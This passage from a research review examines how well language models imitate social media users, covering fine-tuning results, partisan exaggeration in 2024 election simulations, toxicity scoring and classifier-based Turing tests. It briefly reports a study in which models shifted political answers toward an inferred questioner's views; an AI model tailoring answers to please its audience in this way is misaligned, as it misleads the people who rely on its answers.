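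| Luxembourgish | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.291 → 0.897 | 0.579 → 0.605 |
| Qwen3 | 2.427 → 0.886 | 0.578 → 0.610 |
| Ministral | 2.980 → 1.077 | 0.583 → 0.597 |

Their explanation is that the models saw too little Luxembourgish in their original training. Fine-tuning can teach such a model how long comments are and which words tend to appear together, but it may not be enough for the model to predict how a given reader would respond to a given article.

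The distances also rose when the researchers used LuxEmbedder, an embedding model made for Luxembourgish, so the rise is probably not just a result of the original embedding model being bad at the language. With LuxEmbedder, the distance for Qwen3's replies rose from 0.415 before fine-tuning to 0.470 after.

The drop in length doesn't seem to be the main cause, though a shorter comment may leave out some of the points in the real one. In the table, Ministral's replies shrank far more than Llama's, but their meaning moved away from the real replies by only about half as much.

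Anyone who checked only the length of the replies would have concluded that fine-tuning made the simulated Luxembourgish users much more realistic. Word-overlap scores would not have reliably exposed the mistake either. BLEU rose slightly for all three models, and ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, rose for Qwen3 and Ministral but fell for Llama.

The German results fall between the English and Luxembourgish ones. Llama's BLEU score rose from 0.065 to 0.095, but its embedding distance barely moved, from 0.509 to 0.504. The researchers also trained one model on all three languages, hoping that English and German would help with Luxembourgish, but the results were practically the same as with separate training. They acknowledge that the three collections are not strictly comparable. The Luxembourgish one contains moderated comments on news articles, which may be harder to predict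 for reasons unrelated to the language.

A similar problem may exist in the English results, even though form and meaning improved together there. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on material that included comments under BBC and CNN videos and responses to political blog posts. Ordinary fine-tuning reproduced users' tone well, but the replies were often too long and frequently took the opposite position to the real user's. Embedding distance could easily miss such errors, so the English scores in the Schwager study don't rule them out.

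Wu and colleagues instead train a model to describe the user's state of mind, including stance, emotions and values, as well as to write the reply. Another LLM scores the descriptions and replies by how well they fit what the user wrote, and training rewards high scores. This improved the match in content by an average of 16% over the best alternative for each dataset. Scores remained low, averaging about 13 out of 100, compared with about 10 for the untrained model.

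### Why the scores differ from the earlier ones

The BLEU scores for replies after fine-tuning can't be compared directly with those in the Trier group's first study, because the two studies differ in many ways. The English score is far lower here (0.083 against 0.239), while the German score is higher (0.095 against 0.021).

| | Münker and colleagues | Schwager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
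| Fine-tuning method | LoRA | No mention of LoRA |
| Users | The most active | Anyone with four or more exchanges |
| Same users in training and test | Not stated | No |
| Shortest reply | 32 characters | No stated minimum; one real reply is "LOL" |
| Information about the user | History | History and biography |
| BLEU | Smoothed | Smoothing not mentioned |
| Test | Ten random samples of 100 texts | The same 650 users, five times |

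The English data may also differ, but the published accounts conflict. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) describe an English collection of the same size, 7.79 million tweets, as gathered by keyword search rather than through followed accounts. For their experiments, they removed the most frequent repliers so that the model would learn general styles instead of memorising individuals. They used measures other than BLEU, so their results don't resolve this question.

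Nobody has isolated the effect of any of these differences. Before fine-tuning, scores were higher in the new study than in the first in both languages, at 0.053 against 0.019 in English and 0.065 against 0.005 in German. Only the fine-tuned English score fell, so something in the first study's training probably made that score so high. One possible cause is memorised slogans, which the new study's strict separation of users would remove. In German, most of the rise came before fine-tuning, so better training can't be the main reason. The larger model, a longer history or the change in data and scoring are more likely.

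### Do larger models do better?

Schwager and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 on the English data. After fine-tuning, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters both had a BLEU score of 0.058. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.080 and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.081, so the last doubling made almost no difference. The researchers suggest trying models with 70 billion parameters or more, especially for German and Luxembourgish.

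*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included much larger models in a similar test, using Reddit discussions and chatbot conversations instead of posts on X. An LLM judge saw a user's history and two replies, one real and one generated, and rated which was more likely to be real. Without fine-tuning for the task, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters seemed hardly more human than an 8-billion-parameter model that also hadn't been fine-tuned. The larger models' replies were wordy and cautious, like an assistant's.

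On Reddit, however, GPT-5 was notably good at matching what the real user had said. Wang and colleagues think this is because its long replies covered more of the user's points. A large model might therefore be useful for predicting what objections a post will attract, even if its replies would look out of place on the platform.

Wang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write replies that another LLM judge would take for the real user's. Human participants who compared its Reddit replies with real ones picked the generated reply 50% of the time, as they would by guessing, compared with 41% for a version with ordinary fine-tuning. In the same study, replies based on written personas alone seemed about as human as replies based on histories, but matched the content of the real replies less well. This broadly agrees with Schwager and colleagues' preference for histories.

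Newer models still have this problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users of an AI agent built on GPT-5.5, which had to complete tasks for them by talking to them and using software tools. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real users. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, it succeeded in 82% to 84%, because these models tend to be more cooperative and explicit than people. With small models trained to imitate users, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users. Customers with a task to complete differ from people replying to politicians, but a simulated platform full of unusually cooperative users could make a politician's post look much less contentious than it would be on X.

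## Imitating 1,186 users in the 2024 US election

Synthetic users can also be more partisan and ruder than the people they imitate. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* by having six models answer the same posts that 1,186 real X users had answered around the 2024 US presidential election. When the models had only a user's political leaning, they often took the wrong side or none. When they had the user's biography and 30 past posts, they usually took the right side, but they took sides far more often than real people did. The researchers call this generative exaggeration, the tendency of a synthetic user to show a person's most noticeable traits more strongly than the person does. The study appeared in *Online Social Networks and Media* in January 2026.

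### How the study scored a user's politics

The users come from a public collection of 21 million interactions on X about the election. The researchers kept users with at least 50 earlier posts in the collection. These users wrote 3,893 of the replies in the test, about three each.

A classifier labelled each user's earlier posts as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or, if they did not explicitly support either side, neutral (0). The user's leaning was the average label over 50 posts. Users above 0.25 counted as Republicans, users below −0.25 as Democrats, and everyone else as neutral.

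These cut-offs put quite different people in the same group. Someone with 13 pro-Republican posts and 37 neutral ones scores 0.26 and counts as a Republican, although most of their posts took no side. Someone with 25 posts for each party and no neutral ones scores 0 and counts as neutral.

Each model then replied to the posts under two conditions:

- **Leaning only.** The prompt gave the user's score as a number and explained that −1 meant support for Harris or Biden and +1 support for Trump.
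- **History.** The prompt gave the username, the biography and 30 past posts, but not the score.

In both conditions, the researchers also gave the model the conversation so far and required a reply of at most 100 characters. They used a large and a small model from each of three developers: Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They did not fine-tune any of the models, and newer ones have since replaced all six.

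### A consistency score that can be too high

Nudo and colleagues define a measure called ideological consistency to compare replies with a user's politics. Each reply gets a label s of +1, 0 or −1, and each user's group C takes one of the same three values. The loss for one reply is |C − s| / 2, and the consistency score is 1 minus the average loss.

Suppose a Republican user writes four replies, which the classifier labels +1, +1, 0 and −1. The losses are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.375, and the score is 0.625. A synthetic version of this user should also score 0.625. If it writes a pro-Republican reply every time, it scores 1. Despite the measure's name, this higher score indicates a less faithful imitation, because the real user was neutral once and sided with the Democrats once.

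Reaching 0.625 would not prove that the imitation is good, though. One pro-Republican reply and three neutral ones also give 0.625, without the user ever crossing party lines. Neutral users' scores also have a narrower range. Their loss can't exceed 0.5 per reply, so even a synthetic user that is partisan every time scores 0.5.

### More partisan than the people

The effect is clearest in the larger DeepSeek model. When it imitated Republicans and was given only their leaning, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican. Adding their history raised this to 95%. When it imitated neutral users, adding their history lowered the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%.

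The paper's supplement counts replies by label, so it is possible to compare the overall mix with that of the real users.

| | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, history | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemini, history | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Given only users' political leaning, DeepSeek came close to the real mix of replies, but it often matched them to the wrong users. Checking only the totals would therefore favor the version given the least information about users. With users' history, nearly all the neutral replies disappeared. Nudo and colleagues consider the larger Gemini model the most faithful to users' politics in this condition, but it too wrote twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users did.

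Some of the gap may arise because the models' replies are more explicit than people's. A person who answers a Trump post with "he's right and you know it" has taken a side, but someone who sees only that reply can't tell which. A model's reply that includes "#MAGA" shows its side even without the original post. The classifier may therefore count some partisan human replies as neutral, which would make the real users look more moderate than they are.

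### Hashtags and emojis

The human replies contained few of the usual signs of party loyalty. About 97% of all human replies, and 96% of those labelled pro-Democratic, had no hashtag. DeepSeek with history used #MAGA, #MAGA2024 and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often as people did, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. But it used two insulting hashtags, #oldmantrump and #kamalaistheproblem, slightly less often than people did.

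These ratios are unreliable because people rarely used hashtags. The supplement lists only 27 in the 782 human replies labelled pro-Democratic, so one more use of a particular hashtag could change its ratio a great deal. The overall shares are more reliable. The table below combines the supplement's figures for all three labels. In each cell, the first figure is for the leaning alone and the second is for history.

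| | Replies with a hashtag | Replies with an emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% → 8% | 13% → 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% → 27% | 9% → 61% |
| Mistral, large | 24% → 44% | 14% → 48% |
| Mistral, small | 79% → 79% | 81% → 77% |
| DeepSeek, large | 65% → 65% | 26% → 64% |
| DeepSeek, small | 62% → 61% | 35% → 53% |

Nudo and colleagues write that models overuse emojis and hashtags especially when given a user's history. That is true of emojis in five of the six models, but of hashtags only in the large Mistral model. In both Google models, history reduced the use of hashtags. The other three models used hashtags just as often without any of the user's posts, so their overuse can't be an exaggeration of that user's style and looks more like a general default for political tweets.

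In one example from the supplement, the original post attacks people who refuse to vote for Biden, and the real user replied with a warning against voting for him. Gemma 3, imitating this user, began "Exactly! They're letting the radical left destroy everything we hold dear" and then called "Sleepy Joe" a menace. The reply's partisan phrases fit the user's side, but it agreed with a post that argued for the opposite side.

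### Toxic replies

The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1. They counted replies scoring above 0.6 as toxic, which included about 5% of the human replies. All six models wrote very few toxic replies when given only a user's political leaning. The share rose when they were also given the user's history, and both Google models exceeded the human rate. Nudo and colleagues think that toxic posts among the 30 examples weaken the safety training that normally prevents such language.

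A second measure, the toxicity percentile, is the share of the 30 posts in a synthetic reply's prompt that are no more toxic than the reply. A reply at least as toxic as 24 of the 30 posts is at the 80th percentile. If replies were as toxic as the person's other posts, every rank would be about equally likely, the average percentile would be near 50, and a reply would be more toxic than all 30 posts about once in 31 times.

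Nearly all the models were above this level. For the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models, the whole distribution shifted upwards. The Google models' replies were spread fairly evenly over the ranks, except for a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, where a reply is at least as toxic as everything in the prompt.

A high percentile does not necessarily mean that a reply is offensive. If a user's 30 posts are all polite, a mildly irritated reply can reach the 100th percentile. Some of the upward shift might also be realistic, because people's real replies to an infuriating post may well be more toxic than most of what they write. Ranking the real replies in the same way would show whether this is so, but the researchers report percentiles only for the synthetic ones.

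Perspective's scores are also open to doubt. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Perspective scores each text without the conversation around it. It often misses implicit hate, and it flags African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people too readily. In one test on tweets by members of Congress, it agreed poorly with human judgements of incivility, with an F1 of at most 0.33. If people on X insult each other through sarcasm and models use stock phrases, Perspective will detect more of the models' insults and overstate the gap. Researchers can check the scores only until 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

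### Why would a model exaggerate?

Nudo and colleagues think training leads LLMs to reduce complicated political positions to a few overused symbols. An LLM learns to predict the next token, and slogans, labels and polarising phrases help predict the text around them. In their view, the model therefore gives these tokens extra weight.

The experiment is compatible with this explanation but does not test it, because the researchers looked only at finished replies. They did not examine what happens inside the models or compare models with different training. The explanation is also incomplete, because a model that predicted tokens perfectly would write "#MAGA" exactly as often as such users do. Another factor, such as the later training that turns a model into an assistant, is needed to explain why the hashtag appears ten times as often in the generated replies.

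At least two other explanations fit the results. One is that chat models, as mentioned earlier, tend to give the most common answer every time. If a user takes sides in 60% of replies, a model that always picks the most likely kind of reply will take sides in all of them, even if it gives slogans no special weight.

The prompt may also be responsible. It describes the biography as reflecting the user's "ideology" and "values", and it includes an instruction to reply "according to your profile". A person answering a post gets no such instruction. As Nudo and colleagues acknowledge, all the example posts are about the election, so the model has no examples of the same user discussing other topics. They argue that prompt design does not drive the effects, but they tested only one wording for each condition. A simple check would be to keep the 30 posts and remove the sentences about ideology.

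Exaggeration also appears with other methods. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' guesses about American partisans with survey answers. The models placed the two parties further apart than they were, and further apart than human guessers did. The way researchers construct personas can also drive polarisation in whole simulations, according to *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026).

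### Do models caricature the right more than the left?

Nudo and colleagues report that the models distorted both sides but caricatured right-leaning users more consistently. Their clearest evidence comes from comparing individual hashtags, which the models overused slightly more in pro-Republican replies.

Some measures in the supplement point the other way. With history, all six models wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users, and fewer pro-Republican ones. The share of replies with a hashtag also grew more on the Democratic side. For DeepSeek, it was 71% for pro-Democratic replies, compared with 4% for real users, and 60% for pro-Republican replies, compared with 5%. These figures make the claim about the right much less secure than the paper's summary suggests, but they don't show that the left fared worse, because they group replies by their label and not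 by the user's politics.

The stance labels are uncertain. They come from a classifier that Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) present in *Political DEBATE*. Its developers say it works best when a text can be labeled without knowing who wrote it or in what circumstances. Replies on X often need that context. Only 1,363 of the 201,691 documents in the classifier's training and test data were written by machines. Burnham and colleagues also removed documents on which GPT-4 and the human labels disagreed, so their accuracy figures probably leave out the hardest cases. They advise users to check some labels by hand. Nudo and colleagues warn that their classifiers may be biased, but they don't report checking any labels by hand.

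The published numbers suggest that the classifier may have mislabelled some human replies. DeepSeek with history wrote 1,130 pro-Republican replies. Since 95% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, those users can account for at most about 1,190 replies in the whole test. Yet the classifier labelled 1,234 human replies pro-Republican. Even if every reply by a Republican user was pro-Republican, some of the 1,234 must have come from users the study counts as Democrats or neutrals. People do sometimes criticise their own party, but mislabelling is at least as likely an explanation.

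Other research gives some reason to expect an asymmetry. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that when models were told who was asking a set of political questions, their answers shifted about eight times as far for a conservative as for a liberal. The shift was largest in the models that leaned most to the left by default. A model imitating a Republican may likewise have to depart further from its usual way of writing, and may rely more on stereotypes to do so. This is a guess, because answering a conservative's questions is a different task from writing as one.

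In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a platform like X on which every account is an LLM. Conservative-leaning accounts used more toxic language than liberal ones. But the accounts do not represent particular people, so their behaviour cannot be compared with that of human counterparts to check for caricature. Hashemi and Macy also used Perspective, so any political bias in the tool would affect both studies.

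The stereotypes may come partly from what people believe about their opponents. In a survey for *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans favoured environmentally friendly products, while Republicans estimated Democrats' views much more accurately. The study's chatbots expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented, but the Republican chatbot still reflected Republicans' views more accurately than Democrats' beliefs did.

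### GPT-4 as a Reddit user in 2016

GPT-4's imitations of Reddit users were almost the opposite of combative partisans in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025). The study used two communities from the 2016 US presidential election, one supporting Donald Trump and one supporting Hillary Clinton. The researchers removed a real comment from each discussion and asked GPT-4 to write one in its place. The data cover 5,488 comments by 387 users in the Trump community and 5,220 by 100 users in the Clinton community.

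GPT-4 received the user's real comments from 2015, an invented comment praising the community's candidate, an invented comment attacking the candidate, or no comment history. It then labelled all the comments as for, neutral towards or against the candidate.

The model was much better at supporting a candidate than at criticising one. More than half of its comments backed the candidate when it was given the invented supporter's history, but fewer than 30% criticised the candidate when it was given the invented opponent's. When it imitated real users, it wrote almost no critical comments, although 22.3% of the user histories in the Trump community and 11.0% in the Clinton community were against the candidate. At most about 1% of the generated comments in any condition contained violent language.

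The randomness setting does not seem to explain this. The main runs used the lowest setting, where a model always picks the most likely token, which could suppress rare kinds of comment such as dissent. But Cirulli and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with real histories at two higher settings.

The invented histories are a weaker part of the design. Each is a single comment, and some don't fit 2016, when Trump had not yet been president. The Trump supporter wants him "back", and the Trump opponent complains about his "entire time in office". This may have confused the model, so the exact percentages for these two conditions deserve some caution. The loss of dissent among imitations of real users does not depend on the invented histories.

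This pattern depends on GPT-4's labels, and LLMs make labelling mistakes that could exaggerate it. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three smaller models labelled tweets about abortion. Human labellers had marked 67.5% of the tweets as "against", but the models marked only 28% to 44% that way and labelled many of the opposing tweets neutral. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), which covers posts on Bluesky, an LLM's most common mistake was to read neutral posts as support. If GPT-4 made both mistakes, it would find too little dissent and too much support. Having people label a few hundred comments would show how much of the pattern is real.

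In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments by real users of Reddit's largest political forum. After the release of ChatGPT, comments that people had probably written with an LLM's help were more likely than others to echo the post they answered. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while toxicity and hostility fell. GPT-4 showed similar agreement and politeness in the 2016 simulation, though the researchers could only estimate which Reddit comments involved an LLM.

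The X and Reddit results may be less contradictory than they look, because in both studies the synthetic users lost much of the variety in what real people write. On X, neutral users became partisan, and on Reddit, criticism of the candidate disappeared. The models may follow the strongest political signal in the prompt, which would be the user's own posts in the X study and the supportive discussion in the Reddit study. The two experiments differ in models, prompts and labels, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

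### Misjudging public hostility

Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 replies to a senator's post to learn how people would respond. If the real replies resembled those in the X study, about 480 would be neutral and 50 toxic. DeepSeek, given each user's history, would produce only about 75 neutral replies, so the researcher would conclude that nearly everyone who replies is a committed partisan. Gemini, given the same history, would produce more than 50 toxic replies, making the public seem more hostile than it is. If Gemini were given only each user's leaning, the public would seem remarkably polite.

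The extra partisanship can also be support for one party without hostility to the other. A reply with a rainbow and "#kamalaharris2024" is strongly partisan, but it need not express any dislike of Republicans. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one, so the DeepSeek replies could lead a researcher to overestimate it even if none of them contained an insult.

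The error also distorts tests of platform rules. If a model writes toxic replies twice as often as people do, a filter that hides them will seem to remove twice as much abuse as it would on X. If a model hardly ever writes toxic replies, the same filter will seem useless. Researchers can't use one standard correction, because the size and even the direction of the error change with the model and the prompt.

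Even a perfect imitation of these 1,186 people would be a poor measure of public hostility, because each had posted about the election at least 50 times, which most Americans never do.

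## Can a classifier tell synthetic replies from human ones?

A trained classifier can use any pattern that separates synthetic replies from human ones, including differences a researcher would not think to count, as one might count hashtags or insults. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on imitating users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models were given only a written persona, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Better prompts made the replies harder, but still possible, to tell from human ones, and their meaning moved slightly further from what the real users had written.

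### How the test works

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Pagan and colleagues replace the judge with measurements of the text and call their version a computational Turing test. They measure detectability, similarity in meaning and a set of interpretable features.

To measure detectability, the researchers mixed a model's replies with the same number of human messages. They trained BERT, a small language model, to label each text as human or synthetic, then tested it on texts it had not seen. If the two kinds of text were indistinguishable, the classifier would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

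The accuracy also gives a minimum for the share of synthetic replies that would have to change before the two sets could match. For a classifier with accuracy *a*, that minimum is 2*a* − 1, which is 70% of the replies at 85% accuracy and half at 75%. A better classifier might find more differences, so an accuracy of 50% would show only that this classifier couldn't tell the sets apart.

To measure similarity in meaning, the researchers compared the embeddings of each synthetic reply and the real reply to the same post. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0. Unlike with embedding distance, a higher score means the texts are more similar.

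A second classifier showed how the synthetic and human replies differed, because it used only features a person could check, such as word count, average word length, hashtags, emojis and a toxicity score. The researchers also used Empath, a program with word lists for 194 topics and emotions, to find subjects that were more common in one set than in the other.

The X data cover 250 users with 20 replies each. The Reddit data cover 492 users of a politics forum, and the Bluesky data cover 59 clusters of similar accounts, each treated as one user. All the models had to reply in one sentence, which may have made their replies easier to detect, since real users also write fragments and short paragraphs.

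The human messages in the detectability test were a random sample, not the real replies to the same posts. The test therefore measures whether a reply could have come from someone on the platform, not whether it suits the user it is meant to imitate.

### Examples help more than descriptions

Pagan and colleagues started with a plain request for a reply and added one element at a time.

| Element added | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
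|---|---|
| Persona, written by GPT-4o from the user's earlier replies | Almost none, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down by about 2 to 6 points |
| Related earlier posts by the user, found by a search program | Down by a further 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Down for some models, up for others |

The best combination for each model usually lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with the persona alone, and by 15 to 20 in a few cases. For the least detectable models, accuracy fell to between 75% and 85%. The discussion section gives a slightly lower overall range of 70% to 80%. Detection was hardest on X.

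The persona's failure agrees with Schwager and colleagues' finding that a biography alone did not teach a model how long replies should be.

Base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, were generally harder to detect than chat models. Pagan and colleagues think assistant training adds regular stylistic patterns. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should stop using chat models by default, because base models preserve more of the variety in human writing. Model size did not have a similar effect on detection. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 was no harder to detect than the 8-billion-parameter one.

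### Tone is hardest to imitate

Toxicity was an important clue on all three platforms and for nearly all the models. On X, hashtags and emojis also helped the classifier identify synthetic replies, as in Nudo and colleagues' study. With the best settings, these two mattered much less, and average word length became the most important feature. Importance is relative, so word length may have ranked first because the classifier had fewer other clues, even if the difference in word length between synthetic and human replies had not grown.

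Importance scores also don't show whether a model was too rude or too polite. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Nudo and colleagues' study, cites that study's results as evidence that models use considerably less toxic language than people. But in those results, whether models were more or less toxic than people depended on the model and the prompt.

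The best settings removed many differences in topic and emotion. On X, 15 to 20 of Empath's categories commonly differed when the models had only personas. With the best settings, seven categories still differed, including positive emotion, and only for three of the nine models.

With personas alone, Bluesky had the fewest differences and Reddit the most. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to the platforms' conversational cultures, but sample size may also explain it. The samples contain 1,180 replies from Bluesky, 5,000 from X and 9,840 from Reddit, and a significance test detects smaller differences in larger samples.

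Too few angry synthetic replies could ruin a study of how hostility spreads, while words that are slightly too long will hardly affect it, even if both flaws gave the classifier the same accuracy.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

The settings that made replies hardest to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the real ones. The table gives the median similarity on each platform. For the last column, the researchers had the model write 20 candidate replies with the best settings and picked the one closest to the real reply.

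| | Persona only | Hardest to detect | Closest of 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Bluesky | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The scores in the last column can't be achieved in a forecast, because there is no real reply yet to compare the candidates with. The higher scores also partly reflect luck, because the best of 20 varied guesses will usually be closer to the real reply than a single guess.

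Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and accuracy of meaning are competing goals. The decline on Bluesky and Reddit supports this, but the decline on X is only 0.02, about as much as some medians differ between parts of the paper.

The 20-candidate test suggests that the two goals are separate but do not conflict. Choosing the candidate closest in meaning doubled the similarity on X, and detection rates stayed about the same or fell slightly. Choosing candidates for low detectability made replies harder to spot, though never indistinguishable from human ones, and rarely picked the candidate closest in meaning.

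A training method can also make synthetic replies both harder to tell from real ones and closer to them in content. Wang and colleagues trained a model to pass for the real user, and its replies matched the content of the real replies about as well as those of a model trained specifically to match content.

Even a perfect imitation should lose some similarity to the real replies. Suppose a user would reply to a post with mockery 50% of the time, an attack on another politician 30% of the time and a joke 20% of the time. A model that always mocks will choose the same kind of reply as the user 50% of the time. A model that varies its replies exactly as the user does will match only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The second model is the better simulation and is harder to detect, but the first scores higher at predicting individual replies.

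### Why fine-tuning looks better in other studies

Fine-tuning brought clear gains in the Trier study but mixed results here, partly because the two studies measured different things. The Trier study compared generated replies with the real ones, largely by their wording. A model's replies can share more words with the real ones and still have a recognisable style of their own.

That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also made replies harder to detect in the Trier group's *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*. Münker and colleagues gave Qwen3, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, three of a user's earlier exchanges and had it write the next reply. They trained classifiers to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. With the best combination of features for English, F1 was 0.80 for the prompted replies and 0.64 for the fine-tuned ones. Guessing among three equally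 common types would give about 0.33, so the classifiers still detected fine-tuned replies much better than chance.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found a similar order in conversations with simulated customers. Classifiers identified GPT-4o mini's conversations with perfect accuracy, but those from small fine-tuned models were harder to detect.

The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. In Pagan and colleagues' study, fine-tuning helped chat models in particular, while several base models became easier to detect. Fine-tuning can remove the assistant style that chat models have and base models lack. Pagan and colleagues also added fine-tuning last, when examples and related posts had already brought much of the possible improvement, whereas Münker and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing only three exchanges.

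### Readers are easier to fool

Bouleimen and colleagues showed people two discussions under the same Reddit post, one real and one generated, and asked which was human. The 203 participants whose answers counted were right 61% of the time. They were right more often when the generated discussion came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama 3 70B (56%). The models had no personas, only an instruction to behave like Reddit users.

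The most successful participants, who judged at least 80% of their pairs correctly, said they had relied mainly on tone, such as a lack of sarcasm, and on overly formal language. But each person judged only about six pairs. Even if everyone had been equally skilled, about a quarter would have reached 80% by luck. The actual share was 29%.

*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same simulators with both statistics and human readers. It compared simulated Reddit threads with real ones on 12 statistics, including repeated wording, politeness, variation in comment length and how deeply replies branch. A simulator passed on a statistic if two tests showed no significant difference between 150 simulated and 150 real threads. Two samples of real threads, compared with each other, passed about 94% of the time.

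For the human test, 436 annotators compared real threads with simulated ones about the same post. They could choose either thread or answer that they couldn't tell.

| Simulator | Statistics passed, by subject area and newer model | Pairs in which readers did not distinguish the real thread |
|---|---|---|
| ThreadPDG, the researchers' own | 58–100% | 78.7% |
| OASIS | 0–17% | 61.1% |
| SynthPAI | 0–17% | 58.7% |

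The 78.7% depends on a generous rule. A pair counts as "not distinguished" if the people who chose the simulated thread or couldn't tell outnumber those who chose the real one. Typically, 15 people judged each pair. If each had picked one of the three answers at random, the pair would have counted as not distinguished about 91% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so the annotators did somewhat better than chance, even against the best simulator.

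The two weaker simulators show that the human test is easy to pass. OASIS failed on almost every statistic, yet in most pairs readers did not tell its threads from real ones. None of its comments replied to another comment, whereas 46% of real comments did. In one OASIS thread about whether a monitor is better than a television for gaming, all 14 comments mention a desk and three open with the same sentence. A reader who sees one such thread may just think it is dull, but the repetition is obvious over 150 threads.

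Readers judge whether a text could have come from people, while statistical tests check whether the right kinds of text appear in the right proportions. A thousand polite, sensible replies may each look human, but a real crowd would also have written insults, jokes and replies that miss the point. Classifiers also learn from many labelled examples of one model's writing, an advantage most readers lack.

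According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges in live three-way chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had a suitable persona. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. The judges evidently responded to a difference between the model and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A classifier trained on the same chats with correct labels could learn to use that difference to identify the model. This may be why a persona can help a model fool people but do little against a classifier.

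ThreadPDG can produce realistic threads, but it does not predict how people will answer a new post, because its planning step reads the real discussion under the post and copies its reply structure. The program then combines parts of several drafts to bring the thread closer to targets based on the same 12 statistics used in the test. Even with this help, it had trouble matching tone. On news, the subject closest to politics, the GPT-5.4 mini version failed on three statistics, all measures of politeness.

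### Judges who know the person

A reply can seem human without sounding like a particular person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, often ranked simulated answers above the real ones. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often.

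Fine-tuning was better at capturing the volunteer's chat style, while retrieving old messages helped more with opinions. Combining the two worked best. This suggests that a model simulating political replies may need a user's earlier statements even after it has learned the user's style, though results from one volunteer may not hold for others.

Small studies of this kind can also make an imitation look better than it is. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), 20 friends and colleagues of one author chatted with both the author and an LLM imitation. They identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly different from guessing. But with so few rounds, the test could easily miss a real ability to tell the two apart.

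### Newer models, and newer detectors

The models that Pagan and colleagues tested are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones can do better. In ThreadBench, ThreadPDG passed 17% to 42% of the statistics with GPT-4o mini, depending on the subject, and 67% to 92% with GPT-5.4 mini. OASIS and SynthPAI still failed nearly all of them with GPT-5.4 mini, so the improvement also depended on the method.

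*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that GPT-5 still wrote too much like an assistant when imitating users. The researchers hid the last user message in 998 chatbot conversations and asked GPT-5 to reconstruct it. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then rated each message from 1 to 5 on how much it resembled a user's in brevity, informality and the pace at which it gave information. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructed ones 2.94.

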